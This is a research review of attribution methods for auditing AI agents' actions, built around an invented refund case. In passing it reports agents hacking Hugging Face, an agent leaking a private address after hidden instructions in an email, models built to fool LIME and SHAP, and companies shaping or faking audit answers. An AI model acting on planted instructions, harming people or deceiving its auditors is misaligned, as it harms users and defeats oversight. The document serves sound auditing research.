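In language processing, the best-known dispute was about attention. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention is not explanation. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with a single layer of attention on top. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. For many inputs, they also found a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, within about one percentage point in classification tasks. If two very different sets of weights lead to nearly the same prediction, neither seems to be the reason for it.

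Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that this test was too strict. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights separately for each input, and no trained model had produced those weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, the alternative weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. Attention therefore carried some information, even if it was not the only possible explanation. But on two of their six datasets, fixed equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could explain little there.

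Since then, researchers have mostly stopped asking whether attention is an explanation and have instead measured how well it predicts a model's behavior. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* tests its scores by removing sources and measuring the effect. How well attention predicts this effect varies by model, as the comparison of averaged attention with ContextCite showed.

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what they do when attribution methods conflict, and 21 said they had often met such conflicts. The team then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, text and images. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think it is a mistake to ask which explanation is correct, because each method's assumptions define a different question.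 This explains the conflict, but an expert still has to choose. When an auditor asks whether the refund would have gone ahead without the note, the question is definite, and a method can get the answer wrong.

### What Shapley values and integrated gradients leave open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for one large group of methods, the scores alone can't settle such questions. The theorem is about what a user can infer from the scores, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

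The paper's result applies to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. Plain gradients and LIME need not satisfy both, and leave-one-out is not complete, as the first case in the refund example showed.

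The theorem also needs two assumptions about the setting:

- **The feature and the baseline:** the feature can take a range of values around its actual value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- **The class of models:** whatever a model does in that neighbourhood, the class also contains models that behave identically there and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

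Now suppose a user has to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". The user sees only the attribution scores and may apply any decision rule. Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of accepting the first when that is present. The theorem states that

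specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every possible rule. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and already reaches this limit.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose a model decides on refunds from the number of days a parcel is overdue. The chance of a refund is 0.50 at six days, and the average over all the shop's orders is 0.30. Completeness then requires a score of 0.20, the difference between the two. The score is the same whether the chance is rising or falling at six days, as long as the model's behaviour on other orders keeps the average at 0.30. The proof extends this idea to show that, for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model in the class has both.

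An auditor therefore can't infer from a positive score that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from a score of zero that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made the second kind of inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may not produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple functions and trained networks. They prove that complete and linear scores can mislead even for a very simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline over which xⁿ averages between ½ and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each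 of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and explained 20 examples per network. They then tested whether the scores revealed which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat chance.

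None of these networks processed language, and the theorem doesn't transfer directly to agents. A component of a trajectory is either present or absent, so it has no range of nearby values. According to the paper, the proof extends to discrete inputs only if they take more than a few values. Integrated gradients on embeddings fit the theorem more closely, because embeddings vary continuously. But Shapley values for components have the same weakness, since they couldn't distinguish the two refund cases.

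### When an explanation rules anything out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), from Ulrike von Luxburg's group at the University of Tübingen, examines the more basic question of whether an explanation gives its recipient any information beyond the prediction. The recipient starts with a class of models that might be in use. The prediction rules out every model that would have given a different output for this input, and the explanation rules out those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it has some chance of ruling out a pattern of outputs that the prediction alone left possible.

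By this standard, the common methods are uninformative for complex models. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, because a function's slope at one point doesn't constrain its values a short distance away. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A SHAP explanation depends on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep tree can give any outputs on a finite sample by isolating each point in a tiny region, which leaves the SHAP values unchanged. SHAP is also uninformative for models that add up one deep tree per feature, even though it recovers each tree's contribution exactly. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, as long as their number is finite.

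The methods become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple. A limit on how fast the slope can change is enough for gradients, and a limit on depth is enough for SHAP on trees. Some explanations are informative even for very deep trees because they describe a whole region of inputs. Examples are a rule that holds throughout that region and a counterfactual (an input with a different outcome) that is guaranteed to be the closest one. Practical search programs don't guarantee that a counterfactual is the closest, but for a short trajectory an auditor could establish this by trying every removal. If the agent stops paying only when both the note and the delay notice are removed, the auditor knows that it still pays when any one component is missing.

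The negative results hold even when the provider is honest and computes the explanations exactly, and estimated explanations do no better. In this framework, "uninformative" means that the recipient can rule nothing out with certainty. An auditor might accept a high probability instead, but Günther and colleagues leave that version to later work, along with text and language models. Still, it is hard to see what known limit on a large language model could serve the same purpose as a tree's depth.

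*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for rankings, using the proof assistant Lean to check it. Equally accurate models can depend on strongly correlated features in different ways, and no ranking of those features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters more to an auditor who has a proxy than to one who has the acting model, because the proxy may be as accurate and still depend on different components.

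### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues offer a way out, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model to find out. To learn whether an output depends on a feature, an analyst can move the feature to n random values nearby and report a dependence if the output ever changes by more than a set amount. If the output can't change arbitrarily fast, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with probability

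1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the size of the effect, δ is the distance over which the feature moves, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 runs detect the dependence 90% of the time. SHAP and integrated gradients remain unreliable under the same assumption about L, so the advantage comes from testing the dependence directly. Checking ten pixels together for a watermark would take about 20,000 runs for the same 90%, by the paper's estimate, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

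For the refund, it takes much less work to ask directly whether deleting the note would have changed the chance of payment. The auditor needs that chance with the note and without it. Leave-one-out computes exactly this, and no impossibility theorem rules it out. But as Günther and colleagues' work on counterfactuals shows, a single example with a different outcome gives the model's behaviour at that point and guarantees nothing about any other. If the shop wants to know how the note affects customers whose parcels are on time, it has to run those cases too.

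An audit also takes more computation when the auditor doesn't know which component to suspect, and much more if pairs have to be tested too. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies the minimum number of model calls needed to approximate every leave-one-out score at once with a guarantee. The guarantee requires the model's behaviour to be stable in a defined sense, so an auditor would need some evidence of that stability before relying on it.

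### Results for language models

Huang and Chan used their corrected tests to compare eight attribution methods with random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, over three classification datasets and two of open-ended writing. On sufficiency, every method beat random scores on average for both models. The margins were modest. For one model, random scores got 0.427 and the methods got between 0.459 and 0.505. On comprehensiveness, random scores beat three of the eight methods for that model, and beat two and tied a third for the other. Most methods had an advantage only when the test kept more than about half the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

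Some newer methods do better. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) introduced gradient methods that measure how each token affects the model's whole range of predictions or its uncertainty. In token-removal tests on six language models and two datasets, two of these methods significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. This is good evidence of progress because the result holds across several models. However, the comparison was with other gradient methods, so it doesn't show that the new ones are accurate enough for an auditor.

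The evidence for HETA is harder to assess. Pramanik and colleagues report that it beat nine other methods on four models, but their main measures of faithfulness were the two soft tests that Huang and Chan found to be biased. We can't tell from the published scores whether HETA's lead would survive a correction for that bias. A second test used 2,000 paragraphs that joined part of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question, and checked whether the scores fell on the science passage. This is closer to a test of plausibility, because a model may already know from training that photosynthesis takes place in leaves and answer without using the passage. The results of this test are also puzzling. HETA's scores are never negative and reportedly add up to one, so the published formula for the test can't give more than 1, yet HETA's results run from 4.25 to 5.10.

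Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP scores with the effects of interventions inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, and computed SHAP scores for the probe. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how far each increase shifted the model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

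The SHAP scores correlated weakly with the size of these effects (rank correlation 0.256). Their correlation with direction, meaning whether a feature made GPT-2 more positive or more negative, was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. Part of this mismatch may come from the design, because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions acted on GPT-2. An auditor who scores a proxy for the agent's model faces the same difficulty. These figures also use scores averaged over 2,000 sentences, whereas an auditor usually cares about one run. Scores for individual sentences matched direction better, but the average correlation among active features was still weak, at 0.14.

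With a more complex probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the effects, and none significantly predicted their direction. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that their scores are right, since methods that rely on the same assumptions can make the same errors.

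The study's most favourable result came from sentences the researchers had edited themselves, so they knew what had caused the change. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the right direction in 77% of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. The study did not test the components of a trajectory, but if the same holds for them, a high score for the note would be a good reason to investigate it, while a low score would be only weak evidence that the note had no effect.

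## Can the company being audited shape the explanation?

In the studies described so far, the people who computed attribution scores wanted them to be right. But the shop that has to account for the $80 refund would prefer the delay to score higher than the note, and it probably runs the attribution software itself.

### Opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable as evidence in adversarial contexts, where the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. In a dispute over a refused loan, for example, the bank gains from an explanation that the customer can't attack. In a cooperative context, such as a company developing skin cancer software with the doctors who will use it, everyone wants the most informative explanation.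 They wrote about simpler systems than agents, namely models that use a table of facts about a person to decide on a loan or a university place.

They argue that the legal purpose of an explanation is to help people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and that a false explanation does none of these. Someone who has to explain decisions repeatedly has a reason to be truthful, because others may catch a lie and stop trusting them. A bank that explains one refusal to one customer has much less reason to be truthful.

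Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can't be held to the correct explanation because there isn't one. There is no unique way to divide a complicated model into the contributions of its inputs, so whoever designs an attribution method must choose which property of the model it reports. They compare this to clustering data, where an analyst can rule out unreasonable answers but can't show which of two reasonable ones is right.

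The provider can choose the method, its parameters, the model and the reference data used as the baseline. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, each of these choices changed the explanation. Four methods gave markedly different scores for the same prediction about the same person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations for a prediction they shared. In an artificial dataset with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to both moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. A provider can defend any of these options, so it can pick the most convenient explanation without falsifying anything.

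This ambiguity also exists in cooperative settings, where a developer who gets two conflicting explanations can test both and may learn from the conflict. In an adversarial setting, the company being audited has a motive to show only one. The claim that no correct explanation exists applies to questions about how much each component contributed. It doesn't apply to whether the agent would have paid without the note, so the shop has less freedom to shape the answer if the auditor asks that instead.

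A dishonest provider could go further and build a model that misleads the attribution method. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can discriminate by race or gender while both methods produce explanations that make it look unbiased.

### Choices open to an agent's operator

An agent's operator has more choices to make than a bank does, because someone must decide what counts as the input and the output before any attribution method can run.

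| Choice | Defensible options in the refund case |
|---|---|
| How to divide the trajectory into components | Whole messages and tool results, sentences, or single lines |
| Which action to score | The refund call, the amount, or the earlier sentence saying that a refund would put things right |
| Which alternative to compare it with | No delay notice, a parcel that is on time, or a parcel that is ten days overdue |
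| Which proxy model to use | Any of several open models that would also have paid |
| Which runs to show | The original run, a set of reruns, or an average |

If each choice had only three options, the operator could produce 243 analyses and submit one.

The first choice alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose the lookup result states the delay twice, once as a missed delivery date and once as "six days overdue", and the model responds the same way whether it sees one of these lines or both. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a refund is 0.05 with neither the note nor the delay, 0.10 with only the note, 0.30 with only the delay, and 0.90 with both.

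| Division | Component | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay notice as one component | Note | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| | Delay notice | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| Each line as a component | Note | 0.60 | 0.417 |
| | Missed delivery date | 0 | 0.217 |
| | "Six days overdue" | 0 | 0.217 |

Both methods rank the delay above the note in the first division and the note above either line in the second. The model, the run and the formulas are the same in both. Neither division is dishonest, but the shop would prefer the first. An auditor who noticed that the two lines repeat each other could add their Shapley values, which gives 0.433 and puts the delay narrowly ahead again. This wouldn't work for leave-one-out, because both lines score zero.

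Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect on US survey data in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. They kept the model and SHAP unchanged and grouped ages into 12 equal ranges. For one person, age fell from first to fifth in importance. Merging two racial categories into one could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

The other choices also affect the explanation. If the delay notice is compared with a run in which the parcel is ten days overdue, it might score close to zero, because the agent would pay in both runs. A different proxy may depend on different components.

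### Why an outsider would struggle to notice

If a consumer group suspected the shop, it could collect many of the shop's decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many it would need. In their setting, each explanation has a region of similar cases and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. For the refund, the region might be customers who ask about a parcel five to seven days late, and the rule might be that the agent refunds them. The auditor sees the decisions and explanations for a random sample of cases, but can't choose the cases or inspect the model.

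The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning that the rule fails for at least a share γ of the cases in its region. The necessary sample depends on the locality λ, which is the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a sample of this size is enough:

1/ε_2² + 1/(λ γ² ε_1²)

Here ε_1 is the relative error the auditor tolerates in γ, and ε_2 is the error they tolerate in the final estimate. No auditing procedure can avoid the dependence on λ, because only cases inside a region can test its rule. If the sample is much smaller than 1/λ, then for any procedure there is some model and some set of explanations for which it gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time. If one in 10,000 of the shop's customers falls in the region, the auditor needs about 200,000 cases to see 20 from that region.

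Regions can become tiny when the input has many dimensions. For one simple arrangement of data in d dimensions, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a linear rule in a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. This limit is about one case in 20,000 for ten dimensions and less than one in a billion for 20.

Passing this check wouldn't show that an explanation is honest, since a rule can match the model and still mislead. The theorems also don't cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a rule. The problem seems worse for agents. A leave-one-out score for the note depends on how the model responds to the same conversation without the note. Other customers are very unlikely to produce that exact conversation, so collecting their runs would hardly help, and someone has to run the model on it to check the score.

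Even an auditor who can rerun the provider's code may not detect that the provider chose its explanations selectively. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) simulated a provider that avoided explanations mentioning sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to choose whichever explanation changed the fewest features. The auditor found no violations of this rule in ten cases, but a check of 100 cases exposed eight in which the rule favoured a different explanation. The study tested counterfactual explanations rather than attribution scores, but rerunning the code has the same limitation for both. The auditor can confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported result, but can't tell how many other procedures the provider tried first.

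### Fixing the method in advance

One remedy is to make the choices before anyone knows the results. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring in advance the random seeds, which are the numbers that determine a program's random choices. They also want each industry to agree on methods and reporting rules. For the refund, a standard could require the shop to treat each tool result as one component, score the refund call, and report 20 runs with declared seeds.

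*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examines developers who search through many models and present the one that suits them. This choice can go undetected in most audits, even one that refits the model from the disclosed code and data, because nobody has altered the model. If the developer has registered its search plan, an audit of the code and data could confirm that the model came from that plan.

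Hinns and colleagues did not test their remedy on providers trying to evade it. An operator who knows the standard can still design its agent with it in mind, for example by deciding how its tools present a delay. Using a fixed method also makes results easier to compare, but it does not make them faithful.

### Letting the auditor compute the explanation

Bordt and colleagues conclude, more radically, that an examiner with permission to query the model can ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly, on cases the examiner chooses. The examiner would need that permission even to check that an explanation is consistent with the model.

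They call the explanations useless at that point, which seems too strong when queries are limited. In the *XAudit* (2022) experiments, explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst-case results were pessimistic. But *XAudit* leaves incorrect explanations to future research, and an auditor can't assume the shop's explanations are correct. A sensible compromise is to use them to decide what to test first, without counting them as audit results.

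The same idea could help customers. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes letting people affected by a decision test a limited number of their own alternatives on the model. This would give them some say over which comparison the company makes.

The ambiguity remains even if the auditor computes the scores, because the auditor must make the same five choices. The auditor has less reason than the company to prefer a particular answer, but should still report how the ranking changes under other reasonable choices.

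### Statistical checks for tampering

Direct testing works only if the company returns the model's real answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes mixing in hidden verification queries, called canaries, which reveal tampering if the company changes the answer to any of them. If a company alters a tenth of its answers at random and can't recognise canaries, 22 of them have a 90% chance of exposing it. The chance falls to 68% if the company recognises half of the canaries and leaves those answers alone, and to 20% if it recognises nine in ten. Canaries for an agent would have to look like ordinary customer conversations, which is harder than disguising a row in a table.

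Canaries can catch false answers, but they can't catch a company choosing the most favourable of several true ones. Hinns and colleagues tried to detect such selection from the quality of the explanations and found that ordinary random variation often hid it. In each of 100 pairs of runs, one run could change any feature and the other could not change sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so it scored better on a common measure of quality.

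Combining attribution methods may make deception harder. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied LIME and SHAP scores and found that the product resisted manipulation better than either method alone. They tested it only against models designed to deceive one of the two methods, so it is unknown whether it would resist a model designed to deceive the combination.

### Access to the model itself

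All these checks depend on what the auditor may see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor can send inputs and read the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also gets some internal information, such as token probabilities.
- **White-box:** the auditor can examine the weights, internal activity and gradients, and can train the model further.
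- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor gets code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

An auditor can estimate leave-one-out scores with black-box access but needs white-box access to compute integrated gradients. Only outside-the-box access is likely to reveal analyses that the company ran and discarded.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because the auditor can then try new inputs and see how the system behaves. This assumes the company gives auditors the same system it gives customers. Casper and colleagues add that a black-box auditor can't separate the model from filters on its inputs and outputs. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports a proof that a company can make an unfair model look fair, even when its predictions are public, if the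 auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access to a model helps an auditor catch false answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reported a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. They measured the chance that a detector would rate a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, this chance stayed at about 0.50, the same as guessing, however many queries the auditor made. Adding the model's raw scores and three layers of its internal calculations raised it to roughly 0.69, averaged over different amounts of data and sizes of detector.

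Access doesn't guarantee success with language models either. In the same study, detectors with full access to a language model's internal layers and plenty of data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds.

Companies resist giving auditors deep access because it may expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on site, confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing, and interfaces that run an auditor's analysis on the company's servers without releasing the weights.

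A recent investigation used a limited form of on-site access. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigation covered seven specific questions, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published findings. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them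 to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved. The investigators could read in the transcripts what its agents did and wrote, but they could not remove a message and see whether the model would have acted differently. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

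## Can attribution find the step that led to an agent's action?

In a run of many steps, an early component can influence an action through later text. In the refund case, the stored note may have led the model to write that a refund would put things right, and that sentence may then have led to the payment. Scores computed at the moment of payment will tend to favour the sentence, because it comes just before the refund and all but states it. These scores are of little use to an auditor who wants to know where the idea of a refund came from.

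### How reasoning absorbs the credit

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Qwen-3 8B, a small open model. The model had to find several facts scattered through a long text, and it answered correctly both when it replied at once and when it reasoned first. An established attribution method scored all the text before the answer. When the model reasoned first, the original text's share of the credit fell from 19% to 7%, and the rest went to words the model wrote itself.

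The ranking of the original text also got worse after reasoning. When Pan and colleagues left out the model's own words, the top-scoring tenth of the input contained 26% of the key words for direct answers and 9% after reasoning. An auditor therefore can't solve the problem by ignoring the reasoning and reading the rest of the list.

Crediting the reasoning is correct because the answer depends on it. While the reasoning stays in place, the answer may depend very little on the original text, which is also why leave-one-out understates the note's effect.

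In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) found the same problem in conversations where an agent uses tools, and called it provenance collapse. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim rests on the customer's health reason for cancelling and on an insurance field in a record the agent had looked up much earlier. Ordinary attribution gave the highest score to the turn just before the claim, in which a tool confirmed the cancellation. That turn doesn't mention insurance, so a reader couldn't use it to check the claim.

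### Carrying the credit back

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, runs the attribution more than once. The first pass scores everything before the output. The second pass takes the reasoning as its target, weights each word of it by its score from the first pass, and looks for the text that led to those words. With one extra pass, the final score of an input is

w_final = w(0) + ρ × w(1)

Here w(0) and w(1) are the input's scores in the two passes, and ρ is the share of credit that the first pass left on the reasoning. The following numbers for the refund are invented:

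| Component | First pass | Second pass | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Delay notice | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 still unassigned |

The first pass ranks the delay notice slightly above the note. The second pass attributes more of the reasoning to the note, so the note then ranks above the notice.

FlashTrace gets each pass's scores from the model's internal activity. The model builds each token's list of numbers by adding up contributions from other tokens. If y is the total and z is one contribution, the score is

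max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the sum of the absolute values. The score is high if the total would shrink a lot without the contribution. Older methods repeat their calculation for every word of the target, whereas FlashTrace adds the target words together first and calculates once. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, and the next fastest method took over 38 minutes.

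The gain in accuracy was largest on a task in which the model had to follow chains of variable assignments. FlashTrace put between 51% and 76% of the key words in the top tenth of its ranking, and no other method exceeded 26%. On a retrieval task with eight queries, it placed only 7.5% there. These tests have an advantage over most tests on agents, because the researchers planted the evidence and the model couldn't answer without it. But they covered retrieval, mathematics and code, and none involved an agent using real tools.

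Other papers have tried to improve on FlashTrace. *Tracing the Evidence* argues that a small number of passes still leaves too much credit on the reasoning, so it adds up influence along all direct and indirect paths instead. *DeltaTrace* (2026) produces signed scores, which let an auditor see which text counted against an output. On one model, it beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks under one deletion test and 12 of 13 under another.

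A related approach builds a graph that links each piece of text to the earlier pieces that influenced it. CAGE (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) does this for the sentences of a reasoning chain. Pan and colleagues say it requires too much computation for long texts.

Tang and colleagues build such graphs for whole conversations. Their program, Tokengeist, starts from a passage in the agent's output and picks the three earlier turns that score highest under any chosen attribution method. It stops tracing a branch when it reaches a turn from the user or the operator's instructions. If the turn is a tool result, the program goes back to the call that requested it, and if the agent wrote the turn, the program runs the attribution again from there. On customer-service runs by GPT-4.1, with small open models as proxies, this tracing raised the average share of original sources found from 18% to 87%.

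The links between turns were less accurate. On the same runs, with its better attribution methods and two of the proxies, Tokengeist scored 40 to 63 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and false links. One likely reason is that when it works back from an agent's turn, it traces the origins of the entire turn. If the refund agent had apologised and mentioned the delay in one message, the program would trace the apology too. FlashTrace's word-by-word weights reduce this problem.

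### Scoring the components of a run

Qian and colleagues designed their method for agents from the start. They reveal the trajectory to the model one component at a time and record how the probability of the final action changes. The score of component i, which they call its temporal gain, is

g_i = log p(a | C_1, …, C_i) − log p(a | C_1, …, C_{i−1})

where a is the action and C_1 to C_i are the first i components. Unlike the Shapley value, which averages over all possible orders, temporal gain uses only the order in which the components actually arrived.

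In the refund run, the note came before the delay notice. If the agent pays only when it has read both, the note raises the chance of a refund from 0.05 to 0.10, a gain of 0.69, and the delay notice raises it from 0.10 to 0.90, a gain of 2.20. If either is enough, the note gets 2.89 and the delay notice gets zero. Temporal gain can therefore distinguish two cases that Shapley values can't. But if the delay notice had come first, the scores would have been swapped, even with the same model and text.

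Qian and colleagues argue that attribution has to respect the order of events. This seems right for tool calls, because the agent couldn't have used a result before it arrived. The argument is less convincing for a stored note. The scaffold decides whether to insert the note before or after the customer's message, so part of the note's score depends on a formatting choice.

After finding the components with the highest gains, the method scores their sentences. It adds two quantities, called drop and hold. Drop is how far the log-probability of the action falls when one sentence is missing. Hold is the log-probability given that sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the full text so far. The full-text terms cancel, which leaves

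score of s = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | everything except s)

A sentence scores highly if it would nearly be enough to produce the action by itself and the action would be unlikely without it. Testing the first condition means running the model on that sentence alone, with no instructions and no customer, which is a very unusual input.

Qian and colleagues constructed eight trajectories for the tests, and Llama-3.1-70B both acted as the agent and computed the scores. In one trajectory, a financial adviser instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the highest-scoring sentence in that message was about earning $800 with the laptop. In another, an agent leaked a private address after reading an email that contained hidden instructions, and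 the method identified both the email and the instructions.

Five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed most, and Qian and colleagues kept only those that all five had chosen. The method ranked one of these first 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leave-one-out and ContextCite. That gap may amount to only two components out of 16. The comparison also covers only the second stage. The paper gives case studies but no accuracy figure for the first stage, which has to find the right component in the whole trajectory.

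*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) scores an agent's tools instead. The method runs the agent with different subsets of its tools, measures how similar each response is to the original, and computes approximate Shapley values from these similarities. With eight tools, this takes about 130 runs. Because each run starts from the beginning, the scores include effects that pass through later steps, which most of the other methods miss.

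Horovicz tested it on GPT-4o-mini with very simple questions. In a test with seven prompts and four irrelevant tools, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant tools 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of the seven prompts. It is encouraging that the program can identify the calculator as the important tool for a sum, but an auditor of the refund would learn only that the lookup tool mattered, not which result mattered or when. The note would get no score because it isn't a tool.

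### A benchmark for whole trajectories

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest test of temporal gain. Chen and colleagues collected 1,351 trajectories from existing tests of agents' usefulness and security, covering ordinary actions that served the user's task, unsafe actions, and refusals. In each trajectory, they labelled one earlier component as the primary cause of the agent's action, then checked how often temporal gain and leave-one-out ranked that component first.

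| Action | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out | Always choosing the preceding component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1% | 37.2% | 28.6% |
| Unsafe | 34.1% | 54.1% | 35.6% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% | 50.1% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% | 37.9% |

The last column is calculated from the number of cases in which the labelled cause came directly before the action; the paper doesn't report it. Always naming the component directly before the action, without reading anything, would have done slightly better overall than temporal gain. On refusals, it would have been right more than three times as often.

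Leave-one-out clearly beats this simple rule because it finds some of the causes that lie further back, though not many, while the rule always misses them. When the labelled cause came directly before the action, leave-one-out ranked it first in 92% of cases and temporal gain did so in 45%. When other components came between them, the figures were 30% and 32%. Auditors most need help with these distant causes, since anyone reading a log backwards will see the last component first.

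Temporal gain attributes ordinary actions more accurately than the other two kinds, but leave-one-out attributes them least accurately, so the results only partly support Chen and colleagues' claim that ordinary actions are consistently easier to attribute. Temporal gain's 62.1% accuracy on ordinary actions is also raised by easy cases. In 117 of the 409 cases, only the operator's instructions and the user's request came before the action, and both methods got all of these right. In the remaining cases, temporal gain was right 46.9% of the time and leave-one-out 12.0%. Leave-one-out may do badly here because an agent's tool calls show what the task is, so deleting the original request changes little once the agent has started.

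For some unsafe actions, Chen and colleagues also labelled the steps between the cause and the action. The attack chain is the steps through which an attacker's influence spread, and the execution chain is the steps through which the agent carried out the harmful act. The three components that leave-one-out ranked highest included 64% to 90% of the execution steps, depending on the source of the trajectories, but only 21% to 29% of the attack steps. Temporal gain found more of the attack steps than leave-one-out in two of the three sources, but none in the third. An auditor using leave-one-out would therefore learn more about how the agent carried out the harm than about how the attacker caused it.

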